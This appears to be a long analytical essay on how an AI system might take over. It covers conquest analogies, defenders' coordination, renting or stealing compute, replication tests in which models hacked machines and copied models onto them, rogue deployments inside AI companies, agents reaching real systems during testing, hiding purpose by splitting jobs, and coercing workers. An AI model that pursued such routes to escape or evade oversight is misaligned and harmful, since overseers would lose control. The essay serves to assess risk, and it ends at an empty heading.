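An AI system seeking power might also use organisations that people have already built. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from historical cases that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a large region within a few years, even if it starts out knowing little about the place.

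Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, with one or two thousand men at a time.

Counts of the European soldiers are misleading because most of the soldiers in the largest conquests were not European. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, first fought Cortés and then joined him. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of local allies. Pizarro found similar support among peoples the Incas had conquered. At Goa, a local privateer named Timoji encouraged Afonso to attack and brought his own men.

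Such allies made coordination much easier. Tlaxcala's leaders already commanded an army, so Cortés didn't have to recruit, feed and train tens of thousands of soldiers. He only had to reach agreement with a few leaders who had their own reasons to fight. Tlaxcala received privileges for its help, but it ended up under Spanish rule along with its old enemy.

A modern equivalent might be an AI system that helped one government or company defeat its rivals in return for more access and authority. That government or company would already have staff, money and legal standing. Its leaders might know that the system was dangerous and still consider their human rivals the bigger threat.

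The most common objection to the precedent is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, probably including the new emperor. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose death led to a civil war between his sons shortly before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo can point to Afonso, who didn't have this advantage because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But Afonso is also the weakest example of conquest. He took ports that he could attack from the sea, while Portugal kept sending ships, and he did not bring down an inland empire.

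The conquerors were also lucky. Cortés lost hundreds of men when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, and could easily have died with them. Earlier that year the governor of Cuba had sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest him, but Cortés captured Narváez and persuaded most of his soldiers to change sides. Pizarro happened to arrive just as the Inca civil war was ending.

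Kokotajlo's three cases are also all successes. In 1528 the same Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four reached Mexico. Afonso lost Goa within months of first taking it, though he later recaptured it, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. If expeditions like these had succeeded one time in ten, three conquests would have come with 27 failures. Kokotajlo's three cases are good evidence that a small force can win by finding allies, which is mostly what he claims, but poor evidence of how often that would happen.

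The comparison with AI is imperfect, since some differences favor Cortés and others favor the AI system. Cortés could lead a charge and sit down to eat with an ally, and he already knew how Spain had conquered the Caribbean islands. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain, whereas officials in modern governments have read a great deal about AI takeovers. However, an AI system could negotiate with thousands of possible allies at once, would know their languages from the start, and might already work for them.

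### Coordination among defenders

In 1519 the Aztecs and their enemies could have overwhelmed Cortés if they had acted together, but they didn't. People trying to stop an AI takeover would also have to coordinate despite their rivalries. Each government or company might hesitate to turn off a useful system if it expected its competitors to keep theirs running.

Sharing warnings is the easiest part. Suppose a system attempts something suspicious once at each of ten companies, and a company investigates only after it learns of three such incidents. If the companies pool their reports, they will investigate after the third incident; otherwise, none of them will. Companies may still keep quiet to protect their reputations or their customers' secrets.

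How much coordination a shutdown needs depends on where the system runs. If all its copies are on one company's servers, that company can stop it alone. If copies run at ten companies and one surviving copy is enough to start again, all ten have to act. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of shutting its copies down in time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent. If preparation and practice raise each company's chance to 99 percent, the combined chance rises to about 90 percent.

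Defenders have some advantages. They can usually meet and plan openly, while the system would have to coordinate its copies without leaving messages that people could find. Defenders also already have police forces, courts and international agreements, and any of the system's human helpers might report the plan to them.

Defenders could also use AI systems to watch other AI systems around the clock. Claudius's case is a reason not to rely on a copy of the same model, since the copy acting as its chief executive approved about eight of every nine requests it was supposed to screen. A different model would probably have different blind spots, but it would still need to check claims independently, because the Village's other agents spent four days looking for o3's mailing list even though they came from several companies.

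## Money, computing power and access

Companies can shut an AI system down because it runs on chips and electricity that someone has to pay for, in a building that someone owns. On 8 October 2026, a test for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) stopped partway through because the account balance had run out and the rented machine was lost. The researchers had to start the test again on a different chip.

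The shutdown did not destroy the models. A model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can be stored on a disk for years at almost no cost. But the model can't plan, earn money or ask for help until someone loads them onto a chip. Unlike a bankrupt person, who can still think, an AI system needs resources even to think, and money buys more copies or longer thinking. Anthropic expects this dependence to last, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. The company argues that if models could design their own successors without people, the supply of computing power would almost entirely determine the pace of progress.

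A system can earn resources by selling its work, take them by theft or fraud, or receive them from people who want it to use them. These sources differ mainly in who can cut them off. Earnings stop when customers leave or a payment company closes the account. Access to a stolen server lasts until its owner notices. A budget lasts as long as the person who granted it is satisfied, which could be a long time if the system does good work.

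Cryptocurrency makes all of this somewhat easier for a system with no legal identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources in general, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. An agent with a digital wallet can pay without a bank account, but only where sellers accept cryptocurrency.

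### Systems that pay their own way

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to support itself and multiply without human help. Such a system would make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on more copies, faster computing or better versions of itself. The definition does not require the system to escape from its developer, since someone might leak or steal the weights. Thieves could then improve the system's ability to survive.

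METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, took the analysis further in 2024. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, draw on it to list what the system would have to do:

- make money to fund its operations
- acquire new computing resources
- install copies of itself and keep them running
- adapt to changing circumstances and security measures

Following METR, they conclude that a system able to do all of this could operate beyond human control and oversight. Its developer could no longer stop it by monitoring its use or turning off the company's servers. They add that copies which earned more or hid better would outnumber the others, so the population could improve even if no copy planned it. However, selection has no effect when the copies are identical, so they would first have to start changing themselves.

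Even if copies of an AI system running on rented or stolen chips were hard to shut down, they would still be far from taking over. They would probably have only a small share of the world's computing power, and that share might shrink once people knew about them, because chip makers and hosting companies would have a reason to check their customers more carefully.

The models of 2023 were far from able to replicate autonomously. According to Grey and Segerie, GPT-4 and Claude could navigate websites to get computing power and set up a basic server, but they failed at long tasks and struggled when something went wrong. In 2025, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly 2 hours and 17 minutes, but autonomous replication was estimated to require completing tasks that last weeks.

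The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested many of the steps separately. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 replication tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, but worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines afterwards. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete the steps in sequence, undetected. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

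One of the tested skills is passing the identity checks that financial services require, which Grey and Segerie list among the remaining obstacles. Better reasoning can't give a system a legal identity of its own. It can only help the system find a person who will lend one or find a way to deceive whoever is checking, so making a purchase that requires these checks is partly a test of persuasion.

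### What a thousand copies would cost

Whether an AI system could support itself by working depends on the price of renting the chips it runs on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the safety group Palisade Research, reports that a freely downloadable model with 122 billion parameters runs on two H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Somewhat smaller models run on a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In mid-October 2026, renters were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

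A year has 8,760 hours, which gives the following costs for copies that never stop running.

| Hardware for one copy | Rent per hour | One copy for a year | 1,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two H100s at the price renters paid | $5.48 | $48,000 | $48 million |
| Two H100s at the advertised price | $7.06 | $62,000 | $62 million |
| One A100, with a smaller model | $1–2 | $9,000–18,000 | $9–18 million |

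A plausible income is the $24 an hour that Luna agreed to pay the store lead in San Francisco. A copy that sold eight hours of work a day at that rate would earn about $70,000 a year, and a thousand copies would earn $70 million. At the lowest H100 price, they would have $22 million left after paying rent on their chips, enough to rent hardware for about 460 more copies. If they sold only five hours of work a day, they would earn $44 million, too little to rent all their chips. They would break even at about five and a half hours a day.

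A system that runs around the clock could plausibly do that much work, but finding customers might be harder than doing the work. The $510 that the AI Village's agents raised for charity in 2026 would have kept one copy running for about four days. A thousand copies looking for the same kind of freelance job would also compete with one another.

Self-supporting AI systems would also compete with legal businesses. Anyone can download the same model, rent the same chips and sell the same work without having to hide. If many people do, the price of work the model can do will fall towards the cost of running it, and a self-supporting system will have little profit to spend on growth. Crime might pay better because fewer sellers compete, but it gives banks and police a reason to look for the system.

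These figures could be too high, since one installation can usually serve several agents at once. If each pair of H100s ran ten agents at a useful speed, the rent would be about $4,800 per agent per year. On the other hand, anybody can download the model in this example. A system built on a leading company's best model would need weights that the company keeps secret, and might need more chips to run them.

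More ambitious plans also cost more. Amodei's "country of geniuses" has millions of copies. At the rate in the first row, one million copies would cost $48 billion a year and occupy two million H100s. Few customers could rent that much hardware without attracting attention, and the income needed to pay for it would be even harder to hide.

### Computing power without rent

A system could avoid renting computers by breaking into other people's. In Palisade's tests, models had to hack a machine and start a working copy of a model on it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for Opus 4 in May 2025.

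The researchers had Opus and the other models install Qwen, an openly available model, rather than copies of themselves, because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights. The result shows how quickly the models have improved at breaking in, but a system that did this in earnest would be handing its plans to a different model, which might not share its goals.

Real networks are also better defended than the test environments. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly described many of those environments as "like soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, and thought that even moderate monitoring could make the results look much less frightening. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Both could be right, since O'Reilly was judging the existing tests and Ladish was extrapolating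 from a steep trend.

An AI system may not need data-centre chips to survive. Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Such a system would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to turn off.

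The spread would probably be slow. Zhou and Freeman suggest that the number of copies might take days to double. If it doubled every five days, one infected device would become about a thousand in 50 days, which would give defenders some time to respond if they noticed early.

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a further objection that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the model controlling them ran elsewhere. These are good reasons to doubt that such a system could spread today, but weaker reasons to doubt the forecast, which is based on how fast small models have been improving.

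The more lasting limitation is that cheap devices can run only small models. A system that moved from a data centre to a collection of television boxes would be harder to shut down, but it would lose the superior reasoning that was supposed to make it powerful. It might still do a lot of damage as a nuisance or a criminal tool.

A system inside an AI company would not face this trade-off, because the best chips and models are already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents working at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected the robustness of such deployments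 to increase substantially within months.

METR had unusually good access, including to the companies' most capable internal models. But any company could have quietly dropped out before approving the release of its information, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant. If this biased the assessment, it probably made the companies look safer than they were. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

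### Who can cut off the supply

Most capable AI systems depend on a few organisations. A company holds the weights, a data centre runs the chips, a bank or card network moves the money, and a government can give orders to all of them. In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly such orders can take effect.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Controlling access matters because most customers use a model over the internet and never receive its weights, so an order that covered only the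 weights would not have affected them.

Anthropic responded by disabling both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable models in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the order cited national security authorities and that the government had not published it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to. One department could therefore get both models withdrawn by sending a letter.

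In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June the company announced that the controls had been lifted, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

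The episode is strong evidence that a government can cut off a system when one law-abiding company controls access to it. It is much weaker evidence that a government could cut off a system that resists, because Anthropic knew where its models were running and chose to comply, and no one has reported that either model tried to stop it. A letter would not have shut down copies of an open model on thousands of private machines.

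The government was also acting against a company it relied on. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's models as increasingly central to American national security, and mentions reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much this dependence hastened the models' return. But a government that depends on an AI system may have its own reasons to keep it running, even though it is the authority best able to cut the system off.

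### Resources that people hand over

AI systems may be more likely to be given resources than to rent or steal them. Firms and states already give them accounts, budgets and authority, as Andon Labs did for its shops, because an agent that can pay a supplier is more useful than one that has to ask for approval. A business that refuses to do this may fall behind a rival that agrees. On this view, an AI system with bad goals would not need to seize resources, because it could do its job well and wait for people to give it more.

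The evidence on delegation makes this argument plausible. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* examined 177,436 tools published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that let an agent act on other systems, for example by running code or controlling a browser, rose from 24 percent of downloads at the start of that period to 65 percent by the end. The number of published connectors that let agents make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

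Agents also help to build the connectors that give them access. AISI found signs of AI assistance in 55 percent of the connectors that developers created in January 2026, up from 6 percent a year earlier. A shortage of programmers is therefore unlikely to slow delegation much.

These figures count tools, so they don't show how much an agent may spend or whether a person approves each payment. About 90 percent of the downloads were for software development and other computing work. Arrangements inside AI companies are better evidence of how much authority agents have. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, agents there often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of what they did.

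Access to accounts, tools and networks may matter more than the ability to self-replicate. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2025 study which argued that a system's autonomy, persistence, goals and access to tools or networks are far better indicators of danger than whether it can start another copy of itself. For example, an agent that runs a company's payments from one well-guarded server could do more harm than a thousand copies with no accounts.

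People can, however, take back what they have delegated to an agent by cancelling a card, resetting a password or withdrawing a permission, and the agent has no legal right to object. Delegated resources differ from stolen ones in this way, and the June withdrawal shows that the difference holds even for very widely used systems. A large budget is not enough for a takeover, which by definition requires control that people cannot reverse.

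But some effects of an agent's actions remain after its authority is revoked. AISI found that payment tools were concentrated in cryptocurrency, where transactions may be impossible to undo. Closing the account prevents further payments but doesn't recover money already sent. An agent with permission to open accounts or grant permissions to others could also leave behind access that its owner doesn't know about.

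People also have to be willing to use their power to revoke an agent's resources or access, and doing so costs more when they depend on the agent. Suppose a firm's monitoring raises an alarm about an agent that could cause $1 million in damage, and checking requires turning the agent off for a day. If a day without the agent costs the firm $10,000, turning it off is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 percent. If the firm later dismisses the staff who used to do the work, and a day without the agent then costs $100,000, the chance has to exceed 10 percent. The firm would then ignore some alarms it would once have acted on, even though the agent had done nothing to protect itself.

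The firm also leaves damage to everyone else out of its calculation. If $900,000 of that $1 million would fall on outsiders, a firm counting only its own losses would never gain by turning the agent off, because a day's shutdown would cost it $100,000, the most it could lose by leaving the agent on. In a gradual transfer of control, many owners could separately decide to leave their agents running, because each would have a good reason to wait even while still able to revoke access. Firms can make revocation less expensive by retaining some trained staff and practising a day without the agent, but they have to pay for that preparation while the agent still seems to be working well.

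## Physical work: experiments, factories and maintenance

An AI agent with a company account can order a machine in seconds, but someone then has to deliver it, bolt it down, connect the power and diagnose any vibration. A plan that is correct on paper can fail at any of these steps. If 99 of a machine's 100 parts arrive within a week but the last takes three months, the machine can't be completed until that part arrives. Two pumps built to the same specification may need different settings, and both start to wear once they are running.

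Better reasoning helps with physical work. A good planner first orders the part that takes longest to arrive, keeps spares, and may find a design that doesn't need that part. But the planner has to know what is going wrong, and often only the people working on the machine know.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Much of what those people know is tacit knowledge, which they may not be able to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* starts with the most basic thing biologists do, moving liquid from one container to another. AI changes a job a great deal if the hard part is finding information, but less if the hard part depends on feel and years of practice.

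The mirrors that Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are an extreme case, because no single person has the skill to make them. Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that the skill is spread across many employees, who each use different small tricks, sometimes without noticing. He thinks that if a blueprint or a few former employees could reveal the method, China would have it by now. This is plausible, though special equipment and suppliers may also protect Zeiss. Smith's other example is rare earth refining, where Chinese firms have spent four decades learning how to separate the metals cheaply.

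Smith hopes AI could learn such skill from sensors and workers' smart glasses, then improve on it through small trials. Suppose a plant tries one change each working day, or 250 a year, and one in ten raises output by 0.5 percent. After a year, output is up 13 percent. If better reasoning raises the success rate to three in ten, output rises 45 percent. Reasoning matters a lot in this example, but the plant still has to run all 250 trials, and its owner has to let the AI observe the work.

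Some evidence suggests that AI can put tacit knowledge into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that strong models given examples of experts' conversations described the experts' know-how better than the experts did. A weaker model gained nothing from the same material. The study tested written answers, though, and a description of how to hold a tool may not be enough to teach someone to use it. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* goes further and says scientists tend to overestimate how hard their knowledge is to write down.

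### Novices in the laboratory

The best test of whether AI advice can replace hands-on experience comes from Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The researchers mainly measured how many people finished three core tasks that model part of the process of making a virus.

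Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished all three. Forecasters had expected 27 percent and 12 percent, respectively. The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

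So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The participants also had an easier job than someone working alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. However, 40 percent of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, says the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out during it.

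AI helped novices much more on computer-based biology problems, raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The evidence that manual skill explains the difference is mixed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), about a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that skill is often the main barrier for untrained people. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the movements. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

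*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, attributes more of the failure to the AI. It draws on the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right approach and only 12 had made it work, a success rate of 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent.

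The other 65 people in the AI group failed the task. Of these, 17 never requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan and still failed. Bad plans stopped more people than bad technique did, although some of those with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If they are right, the trial is weaker evidence of a permanent limit on AI advice than its headline result suggests.

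The UK AI Security Institute is also more impressed by what AI can do for novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes it as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. By itself, this doesn't show how many of those novices would have succeeded without AI. The obvious next step would be to repeat the Active Site trial with 2026 models and more participants.

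### More ideas than experiments

Professional scientists already have the manual skills, and many now say that experiments hold them back. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published a survey of 637 scientists. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. For 41 percent, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. We would expect work to pile up like this if physical work is a real bottleneck and not just slow to catch up. But the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented.

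Automated laboratories could reduce the backlog. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry experiment and that work with animals is much harder to automate. He also said that existing automated laboratories can be too expensive. *LabVLA* (2026) reports tests of an AI system for laboratory robots, mostly in simulation but also in four benchtop tasks on a real robot arm. According to the paper, such tests leave out equipment that drifts out of adjustment, variation in chemicals, contamination and unforeseen faults.

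AI systems are also still limited by how well they reason about experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews a study in which AI assistants operated a high-powered microscope. Assistants that did well on questions about the subject did not reliably do competent work. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems design experiments in simulated versions of real laboratories, using mostly real data. The best system averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error, which a faster robot would not have corrected, was to accept an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives.

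### Robots in late 2026

Industrial robots are numerous and dependable, but most do narrow jobs. A typical robot arm welds, paints or moves parts that arrive in the same position every time. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. China accounted for 354,000 of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

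Humanoid robots matter more to this question because they could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. Manufacturers are making far more of them than a year ago, but estimates of how many differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a fourth, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) gives the highest.

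| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Chinese national industry group | Over 40,000 | China only |

Company filings are probably more reliable. Liao reports that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for about 820 million yuan including services, or roughly 760,000 yuan (a little over $100,000) each. Smaller models are much cheaper. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a price of about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1. It also says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size robot.

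Most of the factory work that Liao describes is still on trial. UBTECH's robots have handled, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, and at a Beijing conference in August, robots picked items off conveyor belts and stacked boxes. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) also reports that industry is buying more of them. But shipment counts don't measure how often a robot drops something or how many hours it runs before it needs repair. Finding a leak behind a wall is also much harder for a robot than stacking boxes at a trade fair.

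### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that physical production could eventually grow as explosively as some people expect AI to. They expect this growth to start later and be slower than AI's, because a company can copy a trained AI system immediately but needs years to build millions of robots. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

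In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system would advise each of them and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double what each worker produces and triple the output of firms through better organisation. Output could double again as people leave office jobs for manual work. Together, these changes would multiply output by about ten, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

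In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Output explodes only when robots can also build new factories, along with the mines, power stations and machine tools those factories need, because the more robots there are, the faster they can then build more. Otherwise, a factory that makes 10,000 robots a year goes on making 10,000 a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things almost atom by atom.

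Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could double by calculating how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and if it also worked as well as the best people, it would do double that, or $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

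They think a doubling time of five months is too short, because the $100,000 price assumes that someone else has already built the factory and will spread its cost over many years. Doubling that quickly would mean putting up new factories in weeks, when a factory normally takes one to two years. They therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human planning. A second method gives a similar answer. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, which suggests a doubling time of two years before any help from AI. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", so the estimate is loose.

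AI Frontiers gives a much shorter figure of six weeks, which is how long a buyer might take to recover the price of one robot. It assumes that the robot costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. The figure leaves out the time needed to build factories for millions of robots.

The five-month figure depends on how long and how fast the robots work. If charging and repairs limited a robot to 12 hours a day, and it worked only as fast as an average person, it would do $60,000 of work a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories.

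The most important assumption is that robots can do every job in the chain. If they could do only 95 percent of the work and people had to do the rest, the same number of people could support at most 20 times as much output, however many robots there were. This is the problem of complementary inputs again. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some kinds of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth. They are less worried about raw materials, because shortages have not capped economic growth in the past.

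If no such obstacle appeared, growth would speed up. They expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the population initially doubled every year, going from 100,000 robots to a billion would take about 13 years at a constant growth rate, but less than six if the rate doubled after every three doublings of the population. Either period would begin only once robots could do all the work, and nobody knows when that will be.

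Humanoid shipments are already growing faster than this. They rose 300 to 432 percent in a year, doubling every five or six months. But the makers started from very few shipments, and they rely on human workers, existing factories and a supply chain that also serves other industries. The growth therefore shows how quickly firms can expand production of a popular machine, without showing that the machines could expand it themselves.

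Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the final speed limit on biology. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. According to one reply to *The industrial explosion*, the whole estimate is too slow because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. That is a fair point about the limit, but industry has to process its own materials and make computer chips, whereas a fruit fly finds its ingredients ready-made in fruit.

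The country with the best AI might not be the one that advances furthest in industry. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether an authoritarian state could fall behind in advanced AI and still take the lead in industry. China's share of robot production makes this a real possibility.

### People as hired hands

Until robots can do the work, an AI system can pay people to do it. At the prices above, one UBTECH robot costs as much as employing an American manual worker for about two and a half years, and the worker can do far more. People have tacit skills, recover from minor injuries on their own, and can drive, sign for deliveries and enter buildings. They also notice when an instruction makes no sense, as the staff of Luna's shop did.

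An AI system could also hide its purpose by splitting a job among firms, with one making the parts, another assembling them and a third installing the finished product. It could get a lot done this way in a short time. A project that required years of work at one site would be harder to disguise, because the people there would see what it was for.

If a few workers quit, an AI system can usually replace them, by raising pay if necessary. Doubling the pay of 20 technicians who earn $40,000 a year would cost an extra $800,000 a year, which is little for a system that can afford a data centre. But money would not help if everyone refused to cooperate, because it is useful only when people will work or hand over goods in exchange for it. The system would still have its plans and any machines it could control, but nobody would replace a burnt-out transformer.

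However, some people might not refuse. They need wages, and a system that controlled food or electricity could threaten them as well as pay them. Like a human ruler, it could depend on people's labour for a long time if its workers could not organise to stop.

### Running without human maintenance

Doing without people altogether would be much harder for an AI system than relying on their help for a month. In the short term, the system could use what people had already built, including power stations with fuel in store and warehouses full of spare parts, but over a longer period equipment would break.

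Repair matters much more over a year than over a month. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data centre depends on ten systems, such as power, cooling and network connections, and each has a 95 percent chance of getting through a month without a fault that needs a person. All ten would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through a month, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of getting through a year. If robots could fix nearly everything and raised each system's monthly chance to 99.9 percent, the chance of all ten lasting a year would be about 89 percent.

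Repair is also one of the jobs today's robots do worst. Unlike production-line work, which repeats the same task thousands of times, repair involves faults that differ each time, often in cramped places and with parts that don't quite fit. Robots break down too, so the system would need robots that could repair other robots.

An AI system would also eventually have to replace its chips. If 5 percent failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years, so other things would go wrong first. But making the most advanced chips requires machines with mirrors like those Zeiss makes, and making those mirrors takes the skill of a whole organisation. The system could settle for simpler chips and think more slowly, or use those years to learn how to make the mirrors. It would still need factories, materials and many failed attempts.

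An AI system that cared about its own survival would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until it could replace them. This offers only limited protection, because a system might misjudge how much it needed people, or have a goal that it could achieve before the power failed. Companies also have good commercial reasons to build robots that repair machines and run factories, so people may remove this dependence themselves. The length of time a factory or data centre can keep running with nobody on site would be a more useful measure of that change than robot shipments.

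## How risk analyses combine the requirements

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, think an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction, including the ability to keep running without human help. If it needs all four, people could prevent extinction by denying it any one of them. That would be much less reassuring if there were several separate routes to disaster, or if one ability, such as superior reasoning, tended to help the system gain the others.

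### RAND's four requirements

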